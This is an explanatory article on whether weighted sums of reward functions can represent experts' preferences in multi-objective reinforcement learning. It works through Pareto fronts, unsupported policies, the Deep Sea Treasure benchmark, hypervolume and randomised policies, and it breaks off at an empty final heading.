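# Can a weighted sum of reward functions represent the preferences of a population of experts?

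## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a machine, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a high total reward. A reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation. One reward function may be enough when there is one aim and one person to satisfy, but many decisions involve several aims and several people whose preferences matter. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dammed lake. Farmers downstream want the operator to store water for the summer, people on the shore want the level kept low enough to avoid floods, and the power station has its own needs.

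Engineers often handle such conflicts by multiplying each reward function by a weight and training the agent on the sum. Whether this sum can represent the preferences of a population of experts depends on whether each expert has their own weights or the whole group shares one set, and on what criteria the sum must meet to count as representing anyone's preferences.

### The decision problem

The usual model is the multi-objective Markov decision process, which has a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a starting point, a discount factor, and two or more reward functions. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a process that differs from an ordinary Markov decision process only in that each step brings a list of rewards,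 one for each aim, instead of a single number.

Suppose a robot looks after an elderly widower at home. One reward function scores his safety and the other his independence. On the first morning, the robot chooses one of three routines and keeps to it from then on. It can do everything for him, so that he never falls and never decides anything. It can leave him to manage on his own. Or it can stand by and help when he asks, which serves both aims, but neither very well.

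A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given situation, and stochastic if it may randomise. The robot has three deterministic policies, A, B and C, one for each routine.

The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If it is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 today, 0.9 tomorrow and 0.81 the day after, and a reward of 1 every day forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A policy's value vector lists the expected total discounted reward that the policy earns under each reward function. "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes when chance plays a part, which it does not in the robot example.

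| Policy | Routine | Safety per day | Independence per day | Value vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | does everything for him | 1 | 0 | (10, 0) |
| B | leaves him to himself | 0 | 1 | (0, 10) |
| C | stands by and helps when he asks | 0.4 | 0.4 | (4, 4) |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is familiar. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site that has both.

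The weighted sum, or linear scalarisation, turns a value vector into one score, w1·V1 + w2·V2, and so on for longer lists. With a weight of 0.7 on safety and 0.3 on independence, A scores 7, B scores 3 and C scores 4. Roijers and colleagues require the weights to be positive and to add up to 1. The second condition does not rule out any ranking, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change the order of the policies. Allowing a weight of zero as well lets the sum represent an expert who does not care about one of the aims.

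Only the ratio of the weights matters, and it works as an exchange rate. At 0.7 to 0.3, one point of safety is worth two and a third points of independence, whether the man is already very safe or in danger every day. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects to this feature in particular. Collapsing several aims into a weighted sum assumes that a large enough gain on one can make up for any loss on another, which may not be true of some priorities.

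The weighted sum appeals to engineers mostly because it is convenient. Roijers and colleagues show that weighting the totals gives the same score as weighting the rewards at every step and then adding them up. Policy A earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 a day, which comes to 7 with discounting, the same score as before. The problem with several aims therefore becomes an ordinary problem with one aim. Standard methods can solve it, and it always has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

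The convenience has limits even for an engineer who accepts a fixed exchange rate. Hayes and colleagues warn that behaviour does not change in simple proportion to the weights, so doubling the reward for electricity may not double the electricity. The robot is an extreme case, because moving its weights from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.1 changes nothing in the widower's day. A has the highest score both times.

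### Comparing policies without weights

Some comparisons need no weights at all. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no available policy is at least as good on every reward function and better on one. The Pareto front is the set of value vectors that belong to Pareto-optimal policies. (Some authors, Roijers and colleagues among them, use the name for the policies themselves.)

Suppose the robot had a fourth routine with value vector (3, 4). Policy C matches it on independence and beats it on safety, 4 to 3, so nobody who cares only about safety and independence has a reason to prefer the fourth routine. It is not Pareto-optimal, and the designer can discard it without asking anyone how much safety they would trade for independence.

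None of the three original policies is eliminated in this way. On safety and independence respectively, A scores (10, 0), B scores (0, 10) and C scores (4, 4). Each policy is better than each of the others on one aim and worse on the other, so all three are Pareto-optimal and together form the Pareto front.

With a single reward function, any two policies can be compared, because either one earns more or they tie. Hayes and colleagues note that value vectors give only a partial ordering. In the case of A, B and C, that ordering doesn't rank any of the three above another. Ranking them requires a utility function, which is a person's own rule for turning several returns into one score. A weighted sum is one of many such rules, and whether experts' actual rules look like weighted sums is partly an empirical question.

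### Personal weights, or one sum for the group

People who ask whether weighted sums can represent a population may mean either of two claims, and evidence for one does not support the other.

The more modest claim is that all the experts share a list of reward functions, called the basis reward functions, and each expert gives them personal weights. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of this kind for people who compare answers from a language model. The reward that person h assigns to an answer is the inner product of a shared list of features and h's own list of weights, w_h, which means that each feature is multiplied by h's weight for it and the results are added.

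In the widower's home, a nurse might give safety a weight of 0.8 and independence 0.2, while an occupational therapist might give them 0.3 and 0.7. The nurse's scores for A, B and C are then 8, 2 and 4, and the therapist's are 3, 7 and 4. A population can then be described as a spread of weight vectors. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) generalizes this to a population of human types whose weights come from an unknown, possibly continuous distribution.

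The claim fails if an expert cares about something missing from the list, such as the widower's privacy, or combines the items by some rule other than addition. Even if it holds for every expert, it doesn't determine what the robot should do in a house where the nurse and the therapist are both in charge.

The more ambitious claim is that one weighted sum can represent a whole group of experts, each with a complete reward function of her own. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) sets the problem up with individuals who share the same states, actions and transition probabilities but differ in their rewards. The mathematics looks the same as before, but each entry of the value vector now belongs to a person, and each weight expresses how much that person counts. If the nurse cared only about safety and the therapist only about independence, the vectors of A, B and C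 could stay as they are, and (4, 4) would mean that each expert gets 4.

Alamdari and colleagues regard the plain sum of everyone's rewards as a naive answer, because it depends on the scale each person happens to use. If these two single-minded experts have equal weights of 0.5, A and B tie at 5. If the nurse then doubles all her numbers, A rises to 10 while B stays at 5, even though her preferences are unchanged and she would choose the same policy. Personal weights avoid this problem because nobody has to compare the nurse's points with the therapist's.

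Still, there are serious arguments for a group sum. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the usual one in the literature on aligning AI with several people appeals to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. A similar claim also underlies common practice, since developers of language models typically collect comparisons from many people and fit a single reward function to all of them. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue that where those people really disagree, the fitting settles the disagreement by a rule that nobody has openly chosen, rather than just estimating a shared opinion.

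The two claims are connected in one respect, because if every expert's reward is a weighted sum of the same basis functions, then any weighted sum of the experts' rewards is too. If the original nurse and therapist count equally, their average weights are 0.55 on safety and 0.45 on independence. Policy A then scores highest, with 5.5 against 4.5 for B and 4 for C. By the therapist's own weights, though, A scores 3 and B scores 7. The average describes neither expert, even though each expert's own weights described them perfectly.

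Barreto and colleagues show the drawback of a single answer with a simpler case, in which 51% of an audience prefer one reply to a question and 49% prefer the other. Always giving the more popular reply leaves 49% unhappy, while giving each reply as often as people prefer it leaves everybody unhappy about half the time. Their remedy is to find out who is asking, which works for a chatbot with one user at a time but not for a lake that many people use at once.

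### What counts as representing

Even when it is clear whose preferences are at issue, whether a weighted sum can represent them may depend on which of three standards it has to meet. Much of the apparent disagreement in the literature arises because papers don't state which standard they use.

The optimum standard requires the policy that the expert or group wants to have the highest score. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, observe that this standard is almost trivial to meet if the designer may write any reward function. Every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward function. For instance, a designer could get policy C by giving the robot 1 point a day for standing by and nothing for anything else. But that is a new reward function, written by someone who already knew which policy was wanted. A designer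 who can only choose the weights on the safety and independence rewards has much less freedom.

Under the ranking standard, the weighted sum must rank all policies as the expert or group would. Two doctors might both want A most, but if A proves impossible, one would choose C and the other B. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give the order A, C, B, which has the right optimum for both doctors but the right ranking only for the first. Weights of 0.55 and 0.45 give the second doctor's ranking, A, B, C. Skalse and Abate prefer this standard because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward function must also correctly rank the inferior policies that training might produce.

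In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) reach a similar view from a toy problem, a small grid with a goal in one square and a fire in another. The instruction "reach the goal quickly" specifies the best behaviour but doesn't distinguish between an agent that never leaves its starting square and one that walks straight into the fire, although any designer would.

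They also show that the choice of standard can matter even when the designer can write any reward function based on the current situation. One of their examples has two states with two actions in each, and hence four policies. A designer wants three of these to be equally good and the fourth to be worse. No reward function can do this, because if changing the action in either state alone leaves the score unchanged, changing it in both does too, and the fourth policy scores as well as the rest. A suitable reward function does exist if the three acceptable policies may differ in score, so long as each beats the bad one.

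The family of weighted sums meets the coverage standard if varying the weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy. A committee would want this if it planned to look at all the reasonable compromises before choosing and did not trust itself to set the weights in advance. A Pareto-optimal policy that is not best for any choice of weights is called an unsupported policy, and it would be missing from the committee's list. It would also be missing from a convex coverage set, which is only guaranteed to contain a best policy for every choice of weights.

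Whether weighted sums meet this standard can depend on whether a policy may randomise, which is why recent papers seem to contradict each other. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats a 2023 result that training on weighted sums can reach any point of the Pareto front. *Divide and Conquer* (2024), which is about deterministic policies, treats it as known that such methods may miss part of the front. The care robot, as described so far, may not randomise, so weighted sums meet the coverage standard in its case only if some weights make A best, some make B best, and some make C best.

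## Trade-offs that no choice of weights can select

Some weights make A best and others make B best, but none make C best. Let w be the weight on safety, between 0 and 1, and let 1 − w be the weight on independence. A then scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w), and C scores 4w + 4(1 − w), which is 4 for every w. The scores of A and B add up to 10, so the larger is always at least 5, which is more than C's score. C can still come second, as it does when the weights are 0.7 and 0.3.

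C is therefore an unsupported policy, although it is Pareto-optimal. No weights on safety and independence can describe an expert whose first choice is C, where the robot stands by and helps. A weighted sum over a group has the same limitation. C is the only routine that gives something to both the single-minded nurse and the single-minded therapist, but no weighting of the two selects it.

Some weights could select a somewhat better version of C. At (5, 5) it would tie with A and B under equal weights, and at (6, 6) it would win outright for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. Whether any weights can select C also depends on the robot's other options. If the law forbade leaving the widower to himself, B would drop out, and C, still worth (4, 4), would beat A at every w below 0.4.

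### The sliding line and a short proof

*A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) gives a geometrical argument for why weighted sums miss some trade-offs. Each policy can be plotted as a point on a chart with safety along the bottom and independence up the side. For any given weights, all the points with the same score lie on a straight line that slopes downwards, and the ratio of the weights sets its slope. Sliding the line up and to the right raises the score, so the last policy it touches is the best one for those weights.

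At every point on the line through A and B, the two values add up to 10. The values of C add up to 8, so C lies on the inner side of that line. Changing the weights tilts the sliding line, but at any tilt it reaches C before it reaches at least one of A and B. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) makes the same point by noting that straight level lines cannot be tangent to the parts of a front that bend inwards.

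The general proof works for any number of reward functions. Let P1, ..., Pn be other policies, with non-negative shares λ1, ..., λn that add up to 1. Suppose the mixture of their value vectors, λ1V(P1) + ... + λnV(Pn), is higher than V(C) on every reward function.

1. Choose any non-negative weights that are not all zero. The weighted score of the mixture is then higher than the score of C, because every entry of the mixture is higher.
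2. The weighted score of the mixture is also the average, with shares λ1, ..., λn, of the scores of P1, ..., Pn.
3. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so at least one of P1, ..., Pn scores at least as high as the mixture, and therefore higher than C.

For any choice of weights, some policy beats C, though which one may depend on the weights. In the robot's case, an equal mixture of A and B gives (5, 5), which is higher than C's (4, 4) on both aims. If a mixture were at least as high as C on every reward function but only equal on one or more, C could still tie for first place. The mixture here is only a calculation, but it becomes a real option if the robot may toss a coin to choose between A and B.

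The proof requires non-negative weights. With a weight of −1 on each aim, C would score −8 and beat A and B, which would each score −10. But this sum would reward the robot for making the widower less safe and less independent.

A smaller problem is that a weight of zero can lead the robot to choose a policy that is not Pareto-optimal. Suppose the robot had another routine worth (10, 1), which is as safe as A and better for independence. With all the weight on safety, the two would tie, so the robot might choose A even though A would no longer be Pareto-optimal. When every weight is above zero, any policy that maximizes the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal.

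### Convex fronts and fronts with dents

Whether a front contains unsupported policies depends on its shape. The region bounded by the front consists of every point that some point on the front matches or beats on every reward function. The front is convex if a straight line between any two points of this region stays inside it. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) uses the same definition with the directions reversed, because engineers usually minimise objectives rather than maximise them. The robot's front is not convex, since the line from A to B runs outside the region. Many papers on reinforcement learning call a front of this kind concave.

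De Weer and colleagues also give the theorem that completes the proof above. If the region is convex, every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some choice of weights, though it may tie with others. Applying the theorem to the set of all mixtures shows that a Pareto-optimal policy is unsupported if and only if some mixture of the available value vectors is higher on every reward function.

Weights can reach every point on a front that bulges outwards everywhere. The front would have this shape if the robot could divide its hours in any proportion between preventing falls and teaching the man to cook for himself, and each extra hour on either task helped less than the one before.

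A small number of separate policies offers no such assurance, because there are gaps between them. If C has only A and B on either side, it must reach the straight line between them to be selectable. Being better than each of them on one aim isn't enough. *ParetoChat* (2026) lists discrete and non-convex sets of options as cases where a weighted sum may miss trade-offs. In problems that involve choosing a combination of items, the number of unsupported points may grow exponentially with the size of the problem, according to *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025).

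Dents also occur where the options vary smoothly. De Weer and colleagues study the automatic design of structures such as bridges, which involves trade-offs between weight, rigidity and stability. The search may settle on one of several basic layouts, each with its own trade-off curve. The overall front consists of the best stretch of each curve, and it can bend inwards or break off where one layout gives way to another. The care robot would face something similar if it could adjust A and B slightly but not turn one into the other.

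This limitation doesn't matter if the aims hardly conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026), a paper on automatically improving the software around an AI agent, makes this point about its own tests. On one benchmark, two versions of the software made up the front in the early rounds, and by the last round a single version was best on both objectives. A front of two points cannot have a dent, because each point is best under weights that favour the aim on which it wins. How often weighted sums lose something useful therefore depends on the particular problem and can't be determined from the theorem alone.

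### Evenly spaced weights and unevenly spaced trade-offs

Das and Dennis also identified a drawback that affects convex fronts. Evenly spaced weights may produce a very uneven selection of compromises. A designer who doesn't know the front will often try such weights in the hope of an even selection.

Suppose the robot has a dial for how much it helps instead of the three fixed routines. Setting the dial to x, anywhere from 0 to 10, gives x points of safety and 10 − x²/10 points of independence. This front bulges outwards everywhere, so each point on it maximizes the weighted sum for some choice of weights. With weight w on safety and 1 − w on independence, the best setting is x = 5w/(1 − w), capped at 10. Eleven evenly spaced weights give the following results.

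| Weight on safety | Best value vector (safety, independence) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | (0, 10) |
| 0.1 | (0.56, 9.97) |
| 0.2 | (1.25, 9.84) |
| 0.3 | (2.14, 9.54) |
| 0.4 | (3.33, 8.89) |
| 0.5 | (5, 7.5) |
| 0.6 | (7.5, 4.38) |
| 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 | (10, 0) |

The first three settings would be hard to tell apart in the widower's daily life, and the last four are identical. Between (7.5, 4.38) and (10, 0), he loses more than two fifths of all the independence available, but the settings show the designer no option between those two points.

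This happens because the weights determine a slope, and the best point is wherever the front has that slope. Where the front curves sharply, many different weights select almost the same point, and where it is nearly straight, a small change in the weights moves the selected point a long way. To get safety values of 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, the designer would need weights of 0, 0.33, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.67, which she could work out only if she already knew the front. De Weer and colleagues found that, depending on the shape of the front, weighted sums could produce clusters of similar structural designs with gaps between them.

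Trying a finer series of weights would help with the dial, because every gap on that front contains points that some weights select, but it would not help with A, B and C. A designer who sees only the results may not know which situation she is in.

### Deep Sea Treasure

*On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues, 2008) argues that turning several rewards into one score has fundamental limitations as a way of finding Pareto-optimal policies, and presents three test problems with known Pareto fronts. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) makes a narrower claim, that weighted sums cannot find deterministic policies whose expected returns lie in concave regions of the front.

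The usual demonstration is Deep Sea Treasure, a simple grid task that Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues credit to Vamplew's group in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem* (2021). A submarine starts in the top left corner and moves one square at a time. Each step subtracts one point from the time reward, and reaching a treasure adds its value to the treasure reward and ends the episode. There are ten treasures, and in the original version their values rise with distance, from 1 at one step away to 124 at 19 steps away. No chance is involved, so a designer can calculate the whole front and check which trade-offs a learning method has missed.

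Without discounting, the shortest route to each treasure is Pareto-optimal, since a more valuable treasure always takes longer to reach. But the treasure worth 50 takes 14 steps, while the nearest and farthest treasures average 62.5 points in 10 steps. By the proof above, no weights can select the treasure worth 50. The same is true of the other seven treasures between the nearest and the farthest.

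Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé tested this with a learning agent in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, five years after the paper by Vamplew and colleagues. They compared weighted sums with Chebyshev scoring, which judges a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. The weighted-sum agent found two of the ten treasures, while the Chebyshev agent found eight. Seven of the eleven weight settings led the weighted-sum agent to one treasure, and the remaining four led it to the other. They also chose one setting, 0.4 on time and 0.6 on treasure, to get a compromise, but the weighted-sum agent went all the way to the treasure worth 124.

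Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, ran a similar comparison and added Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of good trade-offs as it learns. For the two scoring methods, they used eleven weight settings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They trained the agent for 400,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.9 and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

| Method | Solutions found | Hypervolume | Distance from the true front |
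| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sums | 2 | 777.66 | 4.123 |
| Chebyshev scoring | 3 | 779.28 | 3.611 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 | 0.137 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 | 0 |

The distance in the last column measures how far the solutions on the true front lie from those the method found. Hypervolume measures how much of the chart the solutions cover, and larger is better.

Weighted sums returned only the two extremes, the nearest treasure and the farthest. More training could not have improved on that, because with these discounted values the best choice switches from the nearest treasure to the farthest when the weight on treasure passes about 0.3, and no other treasure is best at any weight. Four of the eleven settings fall on one side of the switch and seven on the other, the same split that Van Moffaert and colleagues found.

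Chebyshev scoring did poorly for a different reason, because in principle some choice of its weights can select any point on a front of any shape. Shah and Jeewa report that both scoring methods found more solutions during training and then lost them, and they suspect that the methods favour certain regions of the front. Comparison with the eight treasures that Van Moffaert and colleagues obtained suggests that learning can fail even where the scoring rule would allow success.

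The one solution that Pareto Q-learning missed, the treasure worth 24, may not have been on the Pareto front once rewards were discounted. Reaching it takes 13 steps, which gives discounted returns of 6.78 for treasure and −7.46 for time. The treasure worth 16 takes only 9 steps and returns 6.89 and −6.13, which is better on both objectives. Discounting therefore removes the treasure worth 24 from the front, and Pareto Q-learning seems to have found all the remaining solutions.

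These results depend on both the treasure values and the rules. Cassimon and colleagues note that the values vary between publications and that one research group changed them to make the problem convex. *Deep Sea Treasure* in MO-Gymnasium, a standard software library, also uses a convex map by default, with the concave map as an option. A claim that weighted sums do well on Deep Sea Treasure may therefore concern a front without the concave region that made the task famous.

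### How hypervolume can conceal the loss

Weighted sums missed eight of the ten solutions by Shah and Jeewa's count, but their hypervolume was only 3% below that of the true front. To calculate hypervolume, researchers pick a reference point that is worse than every solution. With two reward functions, each solution forms a rectangle with the reference point at the opposite corner, and the hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. With three reward functions, it is a volume.

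Shah and Jeewa set the reference point at 0 for treasure and −50 for time. The farthest treasure has a discounted value of 18.61 and a time return of about −8.65, so the rectangle between it and the reference point is 18.61 wide and about 41.35 high, with an area of roughly 770. The nearest treasure adds less than 8 to that area, and all the compromises between the two treasures together add about 24 more.

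Most of that area comes from the distance between the solutions and the reference point. If the reference point for time were −10 instead, every total would fall by about 744. Weighted sums would then cover about 33 and the true front about 57, so weighted sums would miss more than 40% of the front's area, even though the solutions are the same. Van Moffaert and colleagues used undiscounted values and a closer reference point, at −25, which makes the difference much easier to see. They reported 762 for weighted sums and 938 for Chebyshev scoring.

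Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, found other failures that hypervolume does not reflect. Their test problems involve dividing a city's resources between competing needs. On three of the harder problems, one algorithm covered the front widely, but only 16%, 9% and 22% of its solutions had no better alternative among its own results. The researchers recommend reporting this proportion alongside the hypervolume. For a committee of experts, a count of the missing solutions may be more informative than either measure, because a missing compromise could be the one most of them wanted.

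### A task on which weighted sums did better

In Shah and Jeewa's second experiment, by contrast, weighted sums did better than Chebyshev scoring. The experiment used the Four-Room task, in which an agent collects shapes of three kinds on its way to a goal, with a separate reward function for each kind. They tried 64 weight settings and trained for 800,000 steps. Weighted sums reached a hypervolume of 71.38, compared with 49 for Chebyshev scoring, and found more solutions. The solution counts are 12 and 9 in the paper's results table but 14 and 11 in its discussion.

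Shah and Jeewa suggest that only parts of the front in this task are dented, so being able to reach solutions in the dents helps less. Weighted sums may also be easier to learn with, because standard methods rely on adding up rewards step by step, which Chebyshev scoring doesn't allow. The solutions found with weighted sums concentrated on collecting red circles, while those found with Chebyshev scoring mostly balanced green triangles against blue squares.

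The task had too many combinations of situation and action for Pareto Q-learning to handle, and its true Pareto front is unknown. The higher score shows that weighted sums did better than one other method, but it doesn't measure how many trade-offs both methods missed.

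## How randomised policies change the result

So far, the care robot has had to pick one routine with certainty. Suppose it may instead toss a fair coin on the first morning, then do everything for the widower (A) if the coin lands heads and leave him to himself (B) if it lands tails. The equal mixture of A and B, worth (5, 5), is then a policy the robot can follow.

The coin flip has a higher average score on both aims than C, which scores (4, 4). C is therefore no longer Pareto-optimal, so weighted sums no longer miss any point on the front. There are still no weights on safety and independence that select C, though, so if an expert wants the robot to stand by and help, the designer can only offer her a lottery with better averages.

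Researchers call this a mixture policy. It picks one deterministic policy at random at the start and follows it to the end. With a biased coin, the robot can reach any point on the straight line between A and B, so a 30% chance of A gives (3, 7). If the robot could change its routine, it could also toss the coin again every morning and get the same value vector, because each day's expected rewards would be the same.

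### Why the achievable values form a convex set

The general result is easy to believe when mixture policies are allowed. If the robot can choose at random between any two policies, with any probabilities, it can achieve every point on the line between their value vectors, as convexity requires. But many learning methods train stationary policies, whose actions depend only on the current state and not on a random choice made at the start, so it is less obvious that they can achieve the same points.

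Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives a proof for problems with finitely many states and actions. It works by counting visits.

1. Take any policy and find the probability that it takes action a in state s at each step. Multiply the probability for t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor, and add up the results. The total, μ(s, a), is the discounted visit frequency of that pair.
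2. The visits to a state must balance. Their total frequency equals the probability of starting there, plus γ times the frequency of every state-action pair that can lead there, each multiplied by the probability that it does. These are linear equations in μ.
3. Conversely, any non-negative numbers that satisfy the equations belong to some stationary policy. In state s, it takes action a with probability μ(s, a) divided by the total for s. Stationary policies can therefore match the visit frequencies of any policy, even one that remembers its whole history.
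4. The expected return on a reward function is the sum of μ(s, a) × r(s, a) over all pairs, where r(s, a) is the expected reward for that pair. The values are therefore linear in the frequencies.
5. The linear conditions enclose a polytope, a flat-sided shape with finitely many corners, such as a triangle or a cube. A linear formula turns one polytope into another, so the value vectors form a polytope too. Deterministic policies supply its corners.
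6. Let V be the value vector of a Pareto-optimal policy. No other achievable vector is at least as high as V in every entry, so V trivially has the largest total among those that are. The duality theorem of linear programming then supplies non-negative numbers λ1, ..., λk such that V maximises the weighted sum over the whole polytope, with weights 1 + λ1, ..., 1 + λk. All these weights are above zero.

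The robot that chooses afresh each morning has one state and three actions. By the second step, the total frequency M satisfies M = 1 + 0.9M, so M = 10. The frequencies of A, B and C can be any non-negative numbers that add up to 10, and the value vectors fill a triangle with corners (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The Pareto front is the side between the corners for A and B.

### Stationary policies and the older belief

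For more than a decade, researchers generally believed that the value vectors of stationary policies formed irregular shapes. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) say in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that this belief is the main reason weighted sums are considered too weak to find the whole front. They prove that the set of these vectors is convex, and note that this also follows from work on constrained decision problems dating back to the 1980s.

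The paper's running example has two states, here called X and Y, with two actions in each. Whatever the agent does, it is equally likely to be in X or Y at the next step, and the discount factor is 0.5. In X, action 1 gives rewards of (1, 5) and action 2 gives (5, 1). In Y, action 1 gives (10, 1) and action 2 gives (5, 2). An agent that starts in X has four deterministic policies.

| Action in X | Action in Y | Value vector | Weight on the first reward function for which it is best |
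| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | (4, 8.5) | 0 to 1/6 |
| 1 | 1 | (6.5, 8) | 1/6 to 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | (12.5, 2) | 1/2 to 1 |
| 2 | 2 | (10, 2.5) | none |

The last policy is unsupported among deterministic policies, just as C was. But an agent that always takes action 1 in Y, and takes action 1 in X with a probability of 40%, earns (10.1, 4.4), which is better than the last policy on both reward functions. This agent needs no memory, only a new random choice each time it is in X.

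*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares randomised and deterministic policies for tasks with a fixed number of steps. If policies may randomise, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises a weighted sum for some strictly positive weights. If policies must be deterministic, some Pareto-optimal policies may not maximise any such sum, as was the case with C.

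### Tracing the whole front

The front consists of flat pieces between corners, so an algorithm can follow it from corner to corner instead of trying many weights. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that neighbouring corners nearly always belong to deterministic policies that differ in a single state. The exceptions require a numerical coincidence in the rewards or transition probabilities. In the two-state example, the front runs from (4, 8.5) to (6.5, 8) and then to (12.5, 2), and each step changes the action in one state.

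The algorithm finds a first corner of the front by solving an ordinary problem once, with any positive weights. It then evaluates every policy that differs in a single state from the policy at that corner, discards those that are worse than another on some reward function and no better on any, and works out which flat pieces around the corner belong to the front. It repeats these steps at each new corner on those pieces until none remain. A problem with 8 states and 5 actions has 390,625 deterministic policies, but each has only 32 neighbours to check. In tests with 5 or 8 states, 5 to 7 actions and three reward functions, the algorithm found the complete front every time.

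With two reward functions, joining neighbouring corners with straight lines gives the whole front. With three, the corners are not enough to determine the front, because an edge between two corners can lie on the front even when none of the flat faces around it do. Li and colleagues therefore have to test faces and edges separately.

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) obtains similar results for problems that concern the long-run average cost per step instead of a discounted total. An agent can reach any point on an edge of the front by randomising in only one state. The paper gives a formula for the probabilities, which depend on how often each of the two policies at the ends of the edge visits that state. If one policy visits it twice as often as the other, the agent must choose the first policy's action there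 two thirds of the time to get average costs halfway between those of the two policies.

### Deep Sea Treasure with a biased coin

In the discounted Deep Sea Treasure experiment, weighted sums found only the nearest treasure, with treasure and time returns of (1, −1), and the farthest, with about (18.61, −8.65). One of the solutions they missed was a treasure worth 3, five steps away, with returns of about (1.97, −4.095).

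Suppose the submarine heads for the farthest treasure with a probability of about 0.405 and otherwise takes the nearest. Its expected return for time is −1 − 0.405 × 7.65, or about −4.095, which matches the missed solution. Its expected return for treasure is 1 + 0.405 × 17.61, or about 8.1, more than four times that of the missed solution. The submarine needs to randomise only in its first square, where the two routes separate.

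Similar mixtures beat every other treasure between the nearest and the farthest. If the submarine may randomise and only expected returns matter, the designer therefore needs no deterministic policies beyond the two that weighted sums found. But 8.1 points of treasure is an average, and each trip brings back either the smallest treasure or the largest. An owner who needed a moderate amount from every trip would still need one of the eight solutions that weighted sums missed.

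### Ties on flat stretches

Even where every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some weights, those weights may not be enough to select it. At equal weights, A, B and every coin flip between them, fair or biased, score 5. At any other weights, the robot does best to choose A or B for certain. A designer who wants the fair coin must therefore set the weights exactly equal, and even then the maximisation may return A, B or a biased coin instead.

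Lu and colleagues see this as a practical reason why methods based on weighted sums find so few trade-offs. In their two-state example, a stochastic policy can be best only when the weight on the first reward function is exactly 1/6 or 1/2. With a tiny error in either weight, one deterministic policy is best. Most learning methods also favour deterministic policies, so they tend to return corners even at the exact weights.

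Qiu and colleagues instead recommend Chebyshev scoring, which judges a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. With the robot's ideal point at (10, 10), weights of 0.3 on safety and 0.7 on independence select the coin worth (3, 7), and equal weights of 0.5 select (5, 5). Each choice of weights selects a different point on the line. However, this rule is not a weighted sum, and their learning algorithms need stochastic policies. They leave open how to design efficient algorithms for deterministic policies.

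Lu and colleagues' method, concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning (CAPQL), keeps the weighted sum but changes every reward function to include a bonus for randomising. The bonus is a strongly concave function of the action probabilities, so it curves downwards everywhere and turns the flat stretches of the front into curves. Each choice of positive weights then has a single best value vector, which changes only a little when the weights change a little. In practice, the bonus is entropy, which is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely.

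If the robot that chooses a routine every morning receives a bonus of strength α, the best probability for each routine is proportional to e^(r/α), where r is the routine's weighted daily reward. The table gives the resulting returns, excluding the bonus.

| Strength of the bonus | Value vector at equal weights | Value vector at 0.55 on safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | any point from A to B | (10, 0) |
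| 0.02 | (5.00, 5.00) | (9.93, 0.07) |
| 0.1 | (4.84, 4.84) | (6.85, 2.87) |
| 1 | (4.69, 4.69) | (4.86, 4.52) |

A weak bonus breaks the tie and loses almost no reward, but the result still changes sharply when the weights change. A strong bonus makes the robot choose C about a third of the time, which wastes reward and leaves the weights with little influence.

The CAPQL experiments show a similar pattern. Lu and colleagues tried bonus strengths from 0.02 to 0.8 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Stronger bonuses made training faster and steadier, but at 0.8 the final performance fell. Across four simulated robots, CAPQL did better than two established methods based on weighted sums. These tests measured the average weighted return for randomly chosen weights, so they show that CAPQL trained better policies for given weights, but not how much of the front it covered. The robots' movements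 were also continuous, while the convexity proof assumes finitely many states and actions.

### Where the guarantee does not apply

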